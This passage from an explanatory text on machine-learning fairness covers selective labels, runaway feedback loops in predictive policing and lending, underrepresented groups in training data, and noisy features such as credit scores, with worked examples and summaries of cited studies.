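| Real true positive rate | 100 / 200 = 50% | 100 / 200 = 50% |

The plan treats the groups equally, but in the records it appears to favour B by 30 points. A developer who tried to close this gap might also approve 60 of the 100 people in A with medium scores. Both measured rates would then be 80%, but the real rates would be 80% in A and 50% in B. The adjustment would harm B, the group that the lender had previously treated more harshly.

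Kallus and Zhou found the same pattern in the New York stop records. They trained a model to choose whom to stop and search for weapons, and set its cut-offs so that it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the data. They estimated that, across the city's whole population, the rate would still be 11% for white people but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that the people officers stopped were like other residents of the same racial group and police precinct, which is doubtful if officers chose them for their behaviour.

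This doesn't contradict bias reversal, although both results come from the same records. Rambachan and Roth studied how prejudice changes a model's scores without a fairness adjustment, while Kallus and Zhou examined how selection distorts such an adjustment.

### When a model chooses its next training data

Once a model is in use, its decisions determine whose outcomes enter the data for the next version. This creates a *feedback loop*, in which an early error can grow with each round of training.

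Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a simple case in which one officer patrols either the east or the west of a town each day, and the aim is to divide the patrols in proportion to crime. An urn of coloured balls represents the crime records, with one colour for each district. The officer draws a ball to decide where to go and puts it back. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour.

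If both districts have the same crime rate, the officer never learns that the rates are equal. The long-run split between the colours depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

If 10% of patrols in the east and 11% in the west produce a record, 52% of patrols should go west, but eventually all of them do. When patrols are evenly split, the west supplies 52.4% of new records. Once it has 52.4% of all records, it gets the same share of patrols and supplies 54.8% of new records. Each increase in patrols produces more records, which lead to more patrols.

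Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, using estimates of drug use from a 2016 study by Lum and Isaac. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because the reports come in regardless of where officers patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives that district about 60% of the patrols, which is much closer but still too high.

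The remedy is to leave some of the crimes that officers discover out of the model's data. If the east gets 90% of the patrols and the west gets 10%, the police leave out 90% of the crimes discovered in the east and 10% of those discovered in the west. Two districts with equal crime then add equal numbers of records, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the inputs of PredPol, a commercial system, this way, its predictions settled around the right ratio, though they remained noisy. The correction relies on officers discovering crime in proportion to how much there is, so it may fail if they look harder in some places.

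*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. It compared predictive systems with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both methods produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some simulations, the loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. Feedback magnifies imbalances in the records, and these do not always disadvantage the group people expect.

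There is little evidence from real deployments. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2018 field trial by Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues that found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine the effects of long use, when feedback would have had time to build up.

In lending, a feedback loop can permanently hide good borrowers from the lender. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. A single feature is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%. The model multiplies the feature by a weight between zero and some maximum, and the bank lends to anyone whose result is at least zero. Training on everyone's outcomes would set the weight to zero, and everyone would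 get a loan. But if the bank starts with any positive weight, it lends only to the 10%. They all repay, so retraining raises the weight to the maximum. The bank keeps refusing the other 90%, while its records show that every loan was repaid.

The proposed solution also uses the features of rejected applicants. The bank sets upper and lower limits on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then trains the model for the worst case within those limits. In a lending simulation, the results came close to those from retraining with everyone's outcomes. Narrower limits give a stronger guarantee, so the method depends on some reliable knowledge about rejected applicants.

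Feedback also makes unfairness hard to monitor. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that the equal opportunity difference is always zero if a lender calculates it only from people it accepted. Every good borrower among them got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups.

One study simulated a lender whose applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10, which rise after a repayment and fall after a default. Four learning algorithms measured their results only on accepted applicants. Three of them had fairness constraints, but all four ended with gaps of 30 to 41 points between groups in actual true positive rates. The study's own algorithm predicts the outcomes of rejected applicants and accepts more applicants whose outcomes are uncertain, which keeps those predictions reliable. It reduced the gap to 3 points, compared with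 5 for a fairness algorithm that had everyone's outcomes. The lender earned less with it, ending with about 1,250 units of money from a start of 1,000, compared with about 1,625 under the first four algorithms.

The results were weaker in a simulation of school admissions, where the new algorithm left a 12-point gap and the four others left gaps of 14 to 18 points. The theory also requires that any kind of person the model might reject had some chance of being accepted earlier, although a version that mildly violated this requirement still did well in the lending simulation.

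### Testing and correcting for selection

D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that investigators usually have to work with data from the same decisions that the model is supposed to improve. They can start by comparing the features of people with and without recorded outcomes, separately for each group. Large differences show where the model has to extrapolate. Investigators should also find out how the decisions were made. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, outcomes are plausibly missing at random if a lender always followed documented scoring rules, but not if staff overrode the scores or the lender has since deleted some of the features it used.

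The success rates of past decisions can also help show whether groups were held to different standards. In the search example, officers found contraband on 40% of the people they searched in A and 25% in B, which suggests that they searched people in B on less suspicion. But success rates can differ even when the standard is the same, because they also depend on how many high-risk people each group contains.

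Analysts can also calculate how much the missing outcomes could change a group's rate. Officers in the example never searched half of A. If none of those people carried contraband, A's overall rate would be 20%, and if all of them did, it would be 70%. If officers searched the riskier people first, the rate would be between 20% and 40%. B's rate of 25% lies within that range, so the data cannot show which group carries contraband more often. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much such data can establish about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

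When the selection process is known and depends only on recorded features, reweighting can correct for it. Each recorded person gets a weight of 1 divided by their chance of entering the data. In the lending example, the 25 good borrowers with medium scores in B each had a 25% chance, so each counts as four people. The measured true positive rate in B becomes 100 / (100 + 25 × 4) = 50%, which is correct.

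Reweighting fails when selection depended on unrecorded information. In the search example, giving each searched person in A a weight of 2 would leave the score at 400 / 1,000 = 40%. Reweighting also can't represent kinds of people who never entered the data, and it becomes unstable when a few people have large weights. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) reduced this instability by also training on the features of rejected applicants.

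The most direct solution is to give some people the positive decision at random. Randomly approving about 400 rejected applicants in each group would let a lender estimate their repayment rate to within about 5 percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues used a sample of randomly approved loans to check methods that other researchers had mostly tested on accepted clients. They found that tests on accepted clients give misleading results. Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants to improve training helped only modestly, while correcting the evaluation was more useful. They studied accuracy and profit but not differences between groups.

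Random decisions are unacceptable in some fields. Doctors cannot decide by lottery whether to continue life support in order to learn which patients would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' judgments of what would have happened to patients whose recovery is unknown because of a treatment decision. It evaluates these cases separately from those with known outcomes because the experts may be wrong.

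Some judges release more defendants than others. If a judge released everyone, researchers could observe how every defendant behaved after release. When cases reach judges more or less at random, researchers can use the differences between judges to estimate the misconduct rate under such a judge. For example, if 26% of released defendants commit misconduct under judges who release 70%, and 29% do under judges who release 85%, a straight line through these points suggests 32% for a judge who releases everyone.

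*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) applied this idea to New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants overall, and some judges released 85% or more. The method assumes that judges affect misconduct only through their release decisions, and that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being rearrested, and rearrests also depend on policing.

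A conventional model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting for this selection reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the gap, so selection was not the main cause of the disparity. Arnold and colleagues traced the gap to the model's inputs, such as earlier felony convictions, which were more common among Black defendants than among white defendants who posed the same risk.

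## Too few training examples of a group

A hospital may train a diagnostic model on accurate records of patients chosen at random from everyone it treats. If 10,000 of those patients are from group A and 100 are from group B, the model may diagnose group B less reliably because 100 records may be too few to learn from. The usual remedy for this kind of representation bias is to collect more records from the smaller group. In some experiments this narrowed the gap in reliability between the groups, and in others it changed almost nothing.

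### A learning curve for each group

A group learning curve shows how a model's error on a group falls as the training data include more of its members. It often has roughly this shape:

error = *d* + *a* × *n*⁻ᵇ

Here *n* is the number of examples from the group, and *d* is the plateau, the error that would remain with unlimited examples. It consists of the irreducible error, which even the best possible classifier would make with the same features, plus any error that arises because the chosen type of model cannot fit the pattern. The value of *a* determines how much error a shortage of data adds, and *b* determines how fast that error shrinks as *n* grows.

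Suppose that *d* = 0.10, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 for both groups, and that the model learns about each group only from that group's examples.

| Examples from the group | Error | Error due to the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 10 points |
| 400 | 15% | 5 points |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 11% | 1 point |

The hospital's model would be wrong about 11% of patients in group A and 20% in group B. Another 300 records from group B would lower that group's error to 15%, but the next 1,200 would lower it only to 12.5%, and no number of records would bring it below 10%.

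A group's error on the curve depends on its number of examples, not its share of the data. A group that makes up 1% of a million records has 10,000 examples, so its error would be 11%, compared with 10.1% for everyone else.

### When one group's examples help another

Most developers train one model on everybody, so examples from A can also improve predictions for B. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore added a term for the total number of examples, *N*, to an earlier formula by Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag:

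error = *d* + *a*₁ × *n*⁻ᵇ + *a*₂ × *N*⁻ᶜ

If the groups have nothing in common, *a*₂ is zero and only a group's own examples help. If both groups follow the same rule and the model can represent it, *a*₁ is zero and examples from both groups help equally. The table shows this for the hospital, with both exponents set to 0.5.

| What the groups share | Error for A (10,000 records) | Error for B (100 records) | Gap |
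|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*a*₁ = 1, *a*₂ = 0) | 11.0% | 20.0% | 9.0 points |
| Most of the rule (*a*₁ = 0.2, *a*₂ = 0.8) | 11.0% | 12.8% | 1.8 points |
| The whole rule (*a*₁ = 0, *a*₂ = 1) | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0 points |

Groups can share most of a rule. Suppose a linear model predicts income from 20 features, and the groups differ only in their starting level, so each extra year of schooling adds the same amount to income in both. The model can then estimate the 20 slopes from all 10,100 people, and only B's starting level has to be estimated from B's 100 members alone. If the features are normally distributed, the model's expected squared error for B is about 1.2% above the minimum, compared with about 27% for a separate model fitted only to B's members.

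Patterns specific to a group are hard to learn from few examples. In some of their experiments, Rolf and colleagues found that the error for a group rose more steeply as its examples became scarce when the features included group membership. They think the model had too few examples to learn the patterns that applied only to that group.

### From an audit to controlled experiments

Much of the concern about underrepresented groups goes back to *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set balanced by gender and skin type, because two existing sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%). The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

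The audit found a large disparity in those products but could not show what caused it, because the companies had not described their training data and the auditors could not retrain the models. According to Rolf and colleagues, companies responded by collecting more data on the groups that their products served badly, which reduced the errors. This is consistent with the disparity having come from too few training examples of those groups, but the companies may also have changed their models.

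In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested whether gender imbalance in training data causes classifiers to perform unequally for men and women. They trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in the NIH X-rays, with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Each data split had 48,568 images, and men and women had equal numbers of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

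Networks trained on X-rays of one sex ranked patients of the other sex less accurately. Even when the minority sex supplied a quarter of the images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. The same pattern appeared with two other network designs and in a second X-ray collection. The sex ratio must have caused the difference, since nothing else had changed.

The same experiment also shows a limit to the benefit of more examples. There was no significant difference in performance for women between a network trained only on images of women and one trained with half of those images replaced by images of men.

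### Removing a group from the data

Ceccon and colleagues got a very different result when they deleted members of the disadvantaged group. The table gives the average equal opportunity difference, in percentage points, for the same models they used in their label-flipping experiments.

| Data and groups | None removed | 20% removed | 80% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: men, women | 8 | 9 | 9 | 21 |
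| Adult: married, unmarried | 36 | 36 | 37 | 29 |
| COMPAS: white, Black | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Crime: white, other | 33 | 36 | 30 | 28 |
| Folktables: white, other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| German: over 25, younger | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| NIH chest X-rays: men, women | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: light, dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The gap grew significantly only between men and women, in the Adult and chest X-ray datasets. In Adult, training on a fifth of the women was enough to keep the gap at 9 points, so the curve for women must be nearly flat beyond that number. In COMPAS, the gap was about the same whether the training data contained all of the Black defendants or none, so a shortage of Black defendants cannot explain it.

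In the Adult dataset, the gap between married and unmarried people narrowed when the training data included no unmarried people. This is probably because 45% of the married people had high incomes, compared with 7% of the unmarried. A model trained only on married people predicts high incomes more often, so it correctly identifies more of the unmarried people who have them. The smaller gap doesn't mean that the model is better at distinguishing unmarried people with high incomes from those without.

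The deletions also made the training sets smaller. Women supplied 46% of the chest X-rays, so removing theirs left little more than half the images, which may explain some of the increase there. In Folktables the deleted group was only 11% of the sample, and the true positive rates of both groups stayed the same.

The evidence that such deletions do little harm is strongest for tables with a modest number of columns, the kind of data Ceccon and colleagues used most. A logistic regression on such a table has few parameters to estimate, so its performance stops improving after relatively few examples. Neural networks that learn their own features from images have many more parameters to estimate, and most of the contrary evidence comes from images.

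### Experiments in which the mix mattered

Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of two groups in five data sets while keeping the total size fixed. In one, a network sorted pictures by whether the subject moves through the air or on land. One group was animals (birds and horses) and the other was vehicles (planes and cars). In the fitted curves, pictures of vehicles contributed almost nothing to accuracy on animals, and ten times as many pictures of animals would remove about two-thirds of the error caused by having too few of them.

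The Adult dataset was close to the opposite case. With ten times as many women in the training data, the part of the classifier's error on women that depends on their number would fall by only 4%, which agrees with the deletion results. The fits are imprecise, and the paper cautions against relying on the individual values.

The formula can also give developers who care only about average error a reason to over-represent a smaller group in the training data. Suppose B is 10% of the population, and the two groups have the same *a*₁ and an exponent of 0.5. The average error across the population is then lowest when B supplies about 19% of the training data, because the first few examples of a group reduce average error more than further examples of the majority do.

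Giving a small group's examples more weight during training helped most when the group made up an extremely small share of the data. It helped less than a better mix of data did, and it increased the error on a data set of book reviews.

Studies of faces also found that the mix of groups in the training data mattered, though less clearly. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) combined images from existing collections into BalancedFace, a data set with more even numbers across age, race and gender. They then trained the same type of gender classifier separately on BalancedFace and on two of those collections. The table shows the percentage of women each model classified correctly.

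| Women | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83.0 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| Black | 55.0 | 65.0 | 72.1 |
| East Asian | 88.2 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Indian | 76.0 | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 86.5 | 80.7 | 79.0 |
| **Largest gap** | 33.2 | 19.5 | 8.9 |

The largest gap fell by more than half from FairFace to BalancedFace, but about a third of that reduction came from lower accuracy for East Asian women rather than higher accuracy for Black women. The comparison is also weaker evidence about cause than the X-ray experiment, because the researchers split each data set into its own training and test images. The test faces therefore apparently changed along with the training faces, and some collections may contain easier photographs.

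Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, trained face detection models, which find the faces in a picture. They left one group at a time out of the training data and kept the test set and the number of training images fixed. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not reduce the share of that group's faces that the model found. When they left out Black faces, the model found 83.5% of Black faces, compared with 85.7% when they left out Asian faces and 86.5% when they left out Indian faces.

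Even those models found 91% to 92% of Asian and Indian faces, so most of the gap remained when the training data included Black people. Leaving out men lowered the rate for men from 73.0% to 71.1%, and leaving out women lowered the rate for women from 76.0% to 74.5%. These figures are averages of only three training runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied, and one person judged everyone's ethnicity and sex by eye.

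In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues trained networks on seven mixes of images from men and women, ranging from all male to all female, and tested them on balanced data. The standard network did better for men when men supplied 75% or more of the images. It did about equally well for both sexes when the data were balanced or when women supplied 75% or 95%. Only all-female data produced a gap in favour of women, and it was smaller. The researchers ran each mix with five random seeds and did no significance tests, so the asymmetry may not be reliable.

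### Why the results differ

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, compared many groupings within the same data sets, which helps separate the possible explanations. They first trained a model on a random sample, then retrained its last layer on each of 11 mixes of two groups. The mixes were all the same size, and one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The data were chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and handwritten digits.

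For some groups, the mix of retraining data made no difference to accuracy. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether the retraining data contained only older patients or none. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the retraining data contained no images from that source. Three common explanations did not reliably predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the retraining data: that they were rare in the original data, that the model had performed poorly on them, or that positive cases were unusually rare or common among them.

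The distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups, among cases with the same label, predicted how much accuracy on a group fell when it was underrepresented in training. For example, Alloula and colleagues trained a model to distinguish odd from even digits, which requires recognising shapes but not colour. Leaving one of two colours out of the training data barely changed accuracy on that colour, but leaving out the digits on one side of 5 sharply reduced accuracy on those digits.

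They also proved a limit on how much the mix can matter. Let *ε* be the total variation distance between the groups' representations, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two versions of the last layer, trained on different mixes,

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2*ε* + change in overall accuracy

If *ε* is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 0.5 points, no mix can change the group's accuracy by more than 4.5 points. In the experiments, the mix had a larger effect when *ε* was larger, though a large *ε* does not prove that the mix matters. In a further test, the researchers trained a model to keep the groups' representations closer. The distance fell by about 13%, and the small effect of the mix disappeared.

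This helps explain the results of the deletion experiments. A group's own examples matter when the same outcome looks different in that group, as air travel does in birds and planes. They are not necessary just because the features identify the group. The other features revealed ethnicity in the Crime dataset and marital status in the Adult dataset almost perfectly, yet removing the group from the training data did not widen the gap.

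Earlier training is another reason for the differences. In the main experiments of Alloula and colleagues, the model had already seen both groups before the retraining. When they retrained every layer or started from scratch, the mix of groups affected the loss up to ten times as much. Larrazabal and colleagues also retrained every layer, starting from a network trained on everyday photographs. This may be why the sex ratio mattered more in their X-rays.

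Balancing the retraining data by sex or race made little difference for two large models that had each already been trained on over a million radiology images. Balancing the data by the type of X-ray view or procedure raised average accuracy across those groups by about 3 points.

Sample size also matters. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their results with those of a 2022 study by Sies and colleagues of a commercial skin cancer network. That network was trained on more than 150,000 images, also mostly from men, but showed no significant difference between the sexes. Raumanns and colleagues used training sets of about 3,500 images for their comparison by sex. A group with a 5% share would have about 175 examples in the smaller set and 7,500 in the larger one. On the hospital's learning curve, the group's error would be 17.5% with 175 examples and 11.2% with 7,500, assuming the other group's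 examples don't help reduce it. The two studies also differ in other ways, so size is a plausible but unproven explanation for their different results.

### Why equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy

Two groups with the same number of training examples can still have different error rates. Suppose the error rate after *n* examples from a group is 0.10 + *a*/√*n*, where *a* is 1 for group A and 2 for group B because B's members vary more. With 2,500 examples each, the error rates are 12% and 14%, and B would need 10,000 examples to match A's 12%. If B's error rate instead levelled off at 12% or higher, no number of examples would be enough.

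Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, studied this in a mathematical model simple enough to solve. Each of two groups is a cloud of points with its own centre and spread, and a straight boundary that determines its true labels. A classifier that can draw only one straight boundary learns from a mixture of both groups. The researchers used methods from statistical physics to calculate the classifier's accuracy for each group in the limit of very many examples and features, and simulations agreed with the results.

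When the training data had equal numbers of examples from both groups, the classifier was less accurate for the group with the wider spread. That group's members lie further apart, so the same number of examples represents them less well. The classifier could even be more accurate for a tightly clustered group with only 10% of the examples.

In the model, even when the same decision boundary was correct for both groups, a classifier trained mostly on one group could be less accurate for the other if group membership was correlated with the label. The effect was stronger when data were scarce, and it disappeared when the groups had equal numbers of examples and were otherwise the same.

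Training a separate classifier for each group tended to produce worse results for the smaller one. If the groups' boundaries were similar enough and the data were not too scarce, the smaller group did better with a shared classifier, because the larger group's examples helped. The model shows that these effects can occur, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because real data have more complicated structure than two round clouds of points.

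In the skin lesion experiments, Raumanns and colleagues also varied the age mix. The networks were always most accurate for patients aged 50 or under and least accurate for those over 80, even when the training data contained about 820 images from the oldest group and 120 from the youngest. The researchers suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment obscure the signs of cancer in older skin. More images might still help older patients, but the age gap does not come from having fewer images of them.

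Brain scans provide another. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* (2023) reports what its title states, and according to Raumanns and colleagues the training data had equal numbers of women and men. (The learning algorithm can also enlarge a disparity when the data are balanced.)

### Testing whether a shortage is the cause

An investigator can test for a shortage of examples from a group by retraining the model on different amounts of data. The test set must stay the same and contain enough members of the group to measure the model's error on them. Two series of training runs are useful, each with several random seeds.

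In one series of training runs, the total number of examples stays fixed while the group's share rises from 0% to 100%. The total can't exceed the number of examples available from the smaller group, because each group has to fill the whole training set at one end of the range. If the group's error hardly changes as its share rises, its own examples are no more useful for reducing that error than examples from outside the group.

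The other series increases the number of examples from the underrepresented group, for example from 100 to 400 to 1,600, while keeping the other group's examples fixed. This traces the underrepresented group's learning curve under realistic conditions, and the curve's shape suggests what to do next.

| What the runs show | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The group's error is still falling steeply at the largest number | A shortage contributes to the gap, and more examples should help |
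| The error has levelled off well above the other group's | More of the same data will not close the gap; the labels, features or model may be responsible |
| The error falls with the total number of examples, whatever the mix | The groups share a rule, and good examples of either will help |

Three error measurements are enough to estimate the plateau if each training set is four times the size of the one before. With errors of 20%, 15% and 12.5%, the improvement halves from 5 points to 2.5. If it keeps halving, the remaining improvements will add up to another 2.5 points, which puts the plateau at 10%. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the measured errors. A middle error of 15.5% would put the plateau at 6.5%, and one of 14.5% would put it at 11.4%. Even with 1,000 members of the group in the test set, an error near 15% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, more than twice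 that half-point change.

Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to plan a larger collection. They fitted curves relating error to the number of training reviews for two genres, then chose the mix predicted to minimise the error of the worse-served genre. On average, this mix worked better than equal numbers or the genres' natural proportions. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a collection of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. Such curves are more reliable for deciding whether to collect another batch than for predicting the result of a collection many times larger.

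The new examples must also resemble the people for whom the model works badly. In one test, adding 7,401 skin images from a study that contained only benign lesions lowered the AUC from 0.905 to 0.890 on images from the other studies. Wrong labels can also make test results misleading, because a model that learns labeling errors will seem to improve if the test set contains the same errors.

When retraining is too expensive, the distance between groups' representations can suggest which groups to examine first. Alloula and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable for small groups (one of theirs had 60 examples) and that developers could misuse it as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised people. The estimate also depends on the choice of groups. A model whose performance doesn't change with the mix of white and non-white patients in its training data may still need more examples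 of a particular non-white group.

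## Input features that say less about one group

A model can be trained on correct labels and plenty of examples from every group and still predict less accurately for one of them. Suppose a lender judges applicants by their credit files. Most people in group A have ten years of loans and card payments on file, while most people in group B have a single phone contract. Even with a million records from each group, a short file would leave more doubt about whether a person will repay. That doubt would raise the irreducible error for B, so its learning curve would level off at a higher error.

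### Why noisy information pulls estimates towards the average

Suppose applicants' quality *q* is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups. The lender sees only a signal *s*, which is *q* plus random noise with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.5 for group A and 1.1 for group B.

A high signal can come from high quality or from lucky noise, so the best estimate lies between the signal and the average of 0:

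expected quality = *s* / (1 + *σ*²)

The lender multiplies signals from A by 0.80 and signals from B by 0.45, which statisticians call shrinkage towards the mean. An applicant with a signal of 1 therefore has an expected quality of 0.80 in A but 0.45 in B. If the lender approves everyone with an expected quality above 0.5, it approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B.

Stronger shrinkage also keeps B's estimates closer to the average. The standard deviation of the estimates is 1 / √(1 + *σ*²), which is 0.89 for A and 0.67 for B. When the cut-off is 0.5, which is above the average, a smaller share of B exceeds it, so the lender approves 29% of A and 23% of B. When the cut-off is −0.5, a smaller share of B falls below it, so the lender approves a larger share of B than of A.

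An applicant in the table is truly positive if their real quality is above the cut-off. In the last row, the lender does not know each applicant's group.

| Rule | Selection rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 0.5, groups known | 29%, 23% | 76%, 51% | 8%, 10% |
| Cut-off −0.5, groups known | 71%, 77% | 92%, 90% | 24%, 49% |
| Cut-off 0.5, groups unknown | 22%, 28% | 63%, 58% | 4%, 14% |

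Whichever group gets more loans overall, good applicants from B are approved less often than good applicants from A, and a larger share of B's unsuitable applicants get loans. If its inputs reveal the group, a model trained on repayment records would learn the first two rules without anyone programming the shrinkage.

If they don't, a linear model trained on equal numbers from both groups multiplies every signal by 0.58. B's signals are more spread out, so more of them exceed any high bar. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, proved that choosing the highest signals favours the noisier group when there are places for fewer than half of the applicants, and the other group when there are places for more. They also proved that requiring equal selection rates then raises the average quality of those selected. In the example, with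 places for a quarter of the applicants, that average would rise from 0.98 to 1.00. For similar reasons, arguments for ignoring group membership may be misguided when one group's data are noisier, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022).

Noise can cause a disparity even when it is equally strong for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) describes this effect for groups whose true averages differ. Suppose average quality is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, the groups are equally large, and noise makes up 20% of the variance of the signals used to estimate quality. A linear model without group information shrinks everyone's estimate towards the overall average of 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so it underrates A and overrates B. Adding group membership corrects both averages, but the model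 then gives different estimates to people in different groups who have the same signal.

### Unequal selection from balanced, correct data

*Unfair AI* (Haider, Clifton and Zhou, 2022) proves that a classifier can select groups at different rates even if its training data contain no disparity. In the paper's model, the groups are equally large and have the same base rate, every label is correct, and the classifier does not see group membership.

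Test scores help distinguish positive from negative cases only in group A, and school grades only in group B. In the group where each feature is informative, the averages of the positive and negative cases are 10 points apart. Test scores have a standard deviation of 2 around these averages and grades have a standard deviation of 5, so grades predict B's outcomes less well than test scores predict A's.

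The proof covers a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature and combines it with the base rate. If fewer than half of the cases are positive, the classifier predicts "negative" unless there is strong evidence otherwise. B's positive cases provide such evidence less often, so the classifier selects fewer people from B. If more than half of the cases are positive, the classifier predicts "positive" by default and selects more people from B.

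Haider and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data sets of 10,000 people. The true positive rates below follow from their other figures.

| Base rate in both groups | Selection rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21%, 15% | 84%, 40% | 0.3%, 7% |
| 50% | 50%, 49% | 97%, 73% | 3%, 26% |
| 75% | 78%, 86% | 100%, 94% | 14%, 61% |

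At a base rate of 50%, the selection rates are almost equal, so comparing them would not reveal the 24-point gap in true positive rates. When both features had a standard deviation of 2, the selection rates in each row were nearly the same.

The size of the effect depends on the algorithm. At a base rate of 25%, a decision tree selected 21.7% of each group, but its false positive rates still differed, at 2% for A and 9% for B. Two fairness methods also narrowed the gap in selection rates but left a gap in false positive rates. Scarcity widened the gap in selection rates. When there were places for a tenth of the applicants and a quarter were qualified, the classifier selected 15% of A and 5% of B.

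The evidence that real data have this problem is weaker. Haider and colleagues report that single features in COMPAS predicted reoffending up to 11 percentage points more accurately for white defendants than for Black defendants. But the base rates of reoffending differed by 14 points, and even a useless feature seems more accurate in a group where one outcome is much more common, because a classifier that always guesses that outcome will often be right. When all the features were used together, accuracy differed by only half a point.

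### Noisy credit scores in the American mortgage market

The most detailed evidence comes from lending. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to property records, lenders' details and marketing data. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default after a mortgage application.

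Mortgage records show repayment only for applicants who got a loan, so Blattner and Nelson needed another measure of risk for those whom lenders refused. They treated an applicant as rejected if a mortgage lender had checked their credit report but no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. About 91% of these people had some other form of credit. Blattner and Nelson counted them as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity line in the two years after applying, and used the same measure for approved applicants.

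This measure is itself a proxy label for mortgage default. Among approved applicants, it flagged 35% of those who fell 90 days behind on their mortgages, and 42% of the people it flagged had fallen that far behind. If it tracks mortgage default less closely for one group, it could distort the comparison between groups.

The score's AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower than the 0.863 for others. It was 0.787 for low-income applicants, 9% lower than the 0.868 for those with higher incomes.

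Blattner and Nelson next asked whether the scoring method was the cause. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using 219 variables from the credit reports. The table shows the AUC on test data for VantageScore and for the most accurate of these models, which combines many decision trees.

| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Minority gap | Low-income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.086 |
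| New model, trained on everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Separate new model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| New model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

The new model performed better for both groups, but training separate models or weighting the groups equally did little to narrow the gaps. The separate models used similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that one rule fits both groups. A shortage of minority examples probably doesn't explain the gaps either, since reducing the majority's training data to the same size barely lowered accuracy for that group.

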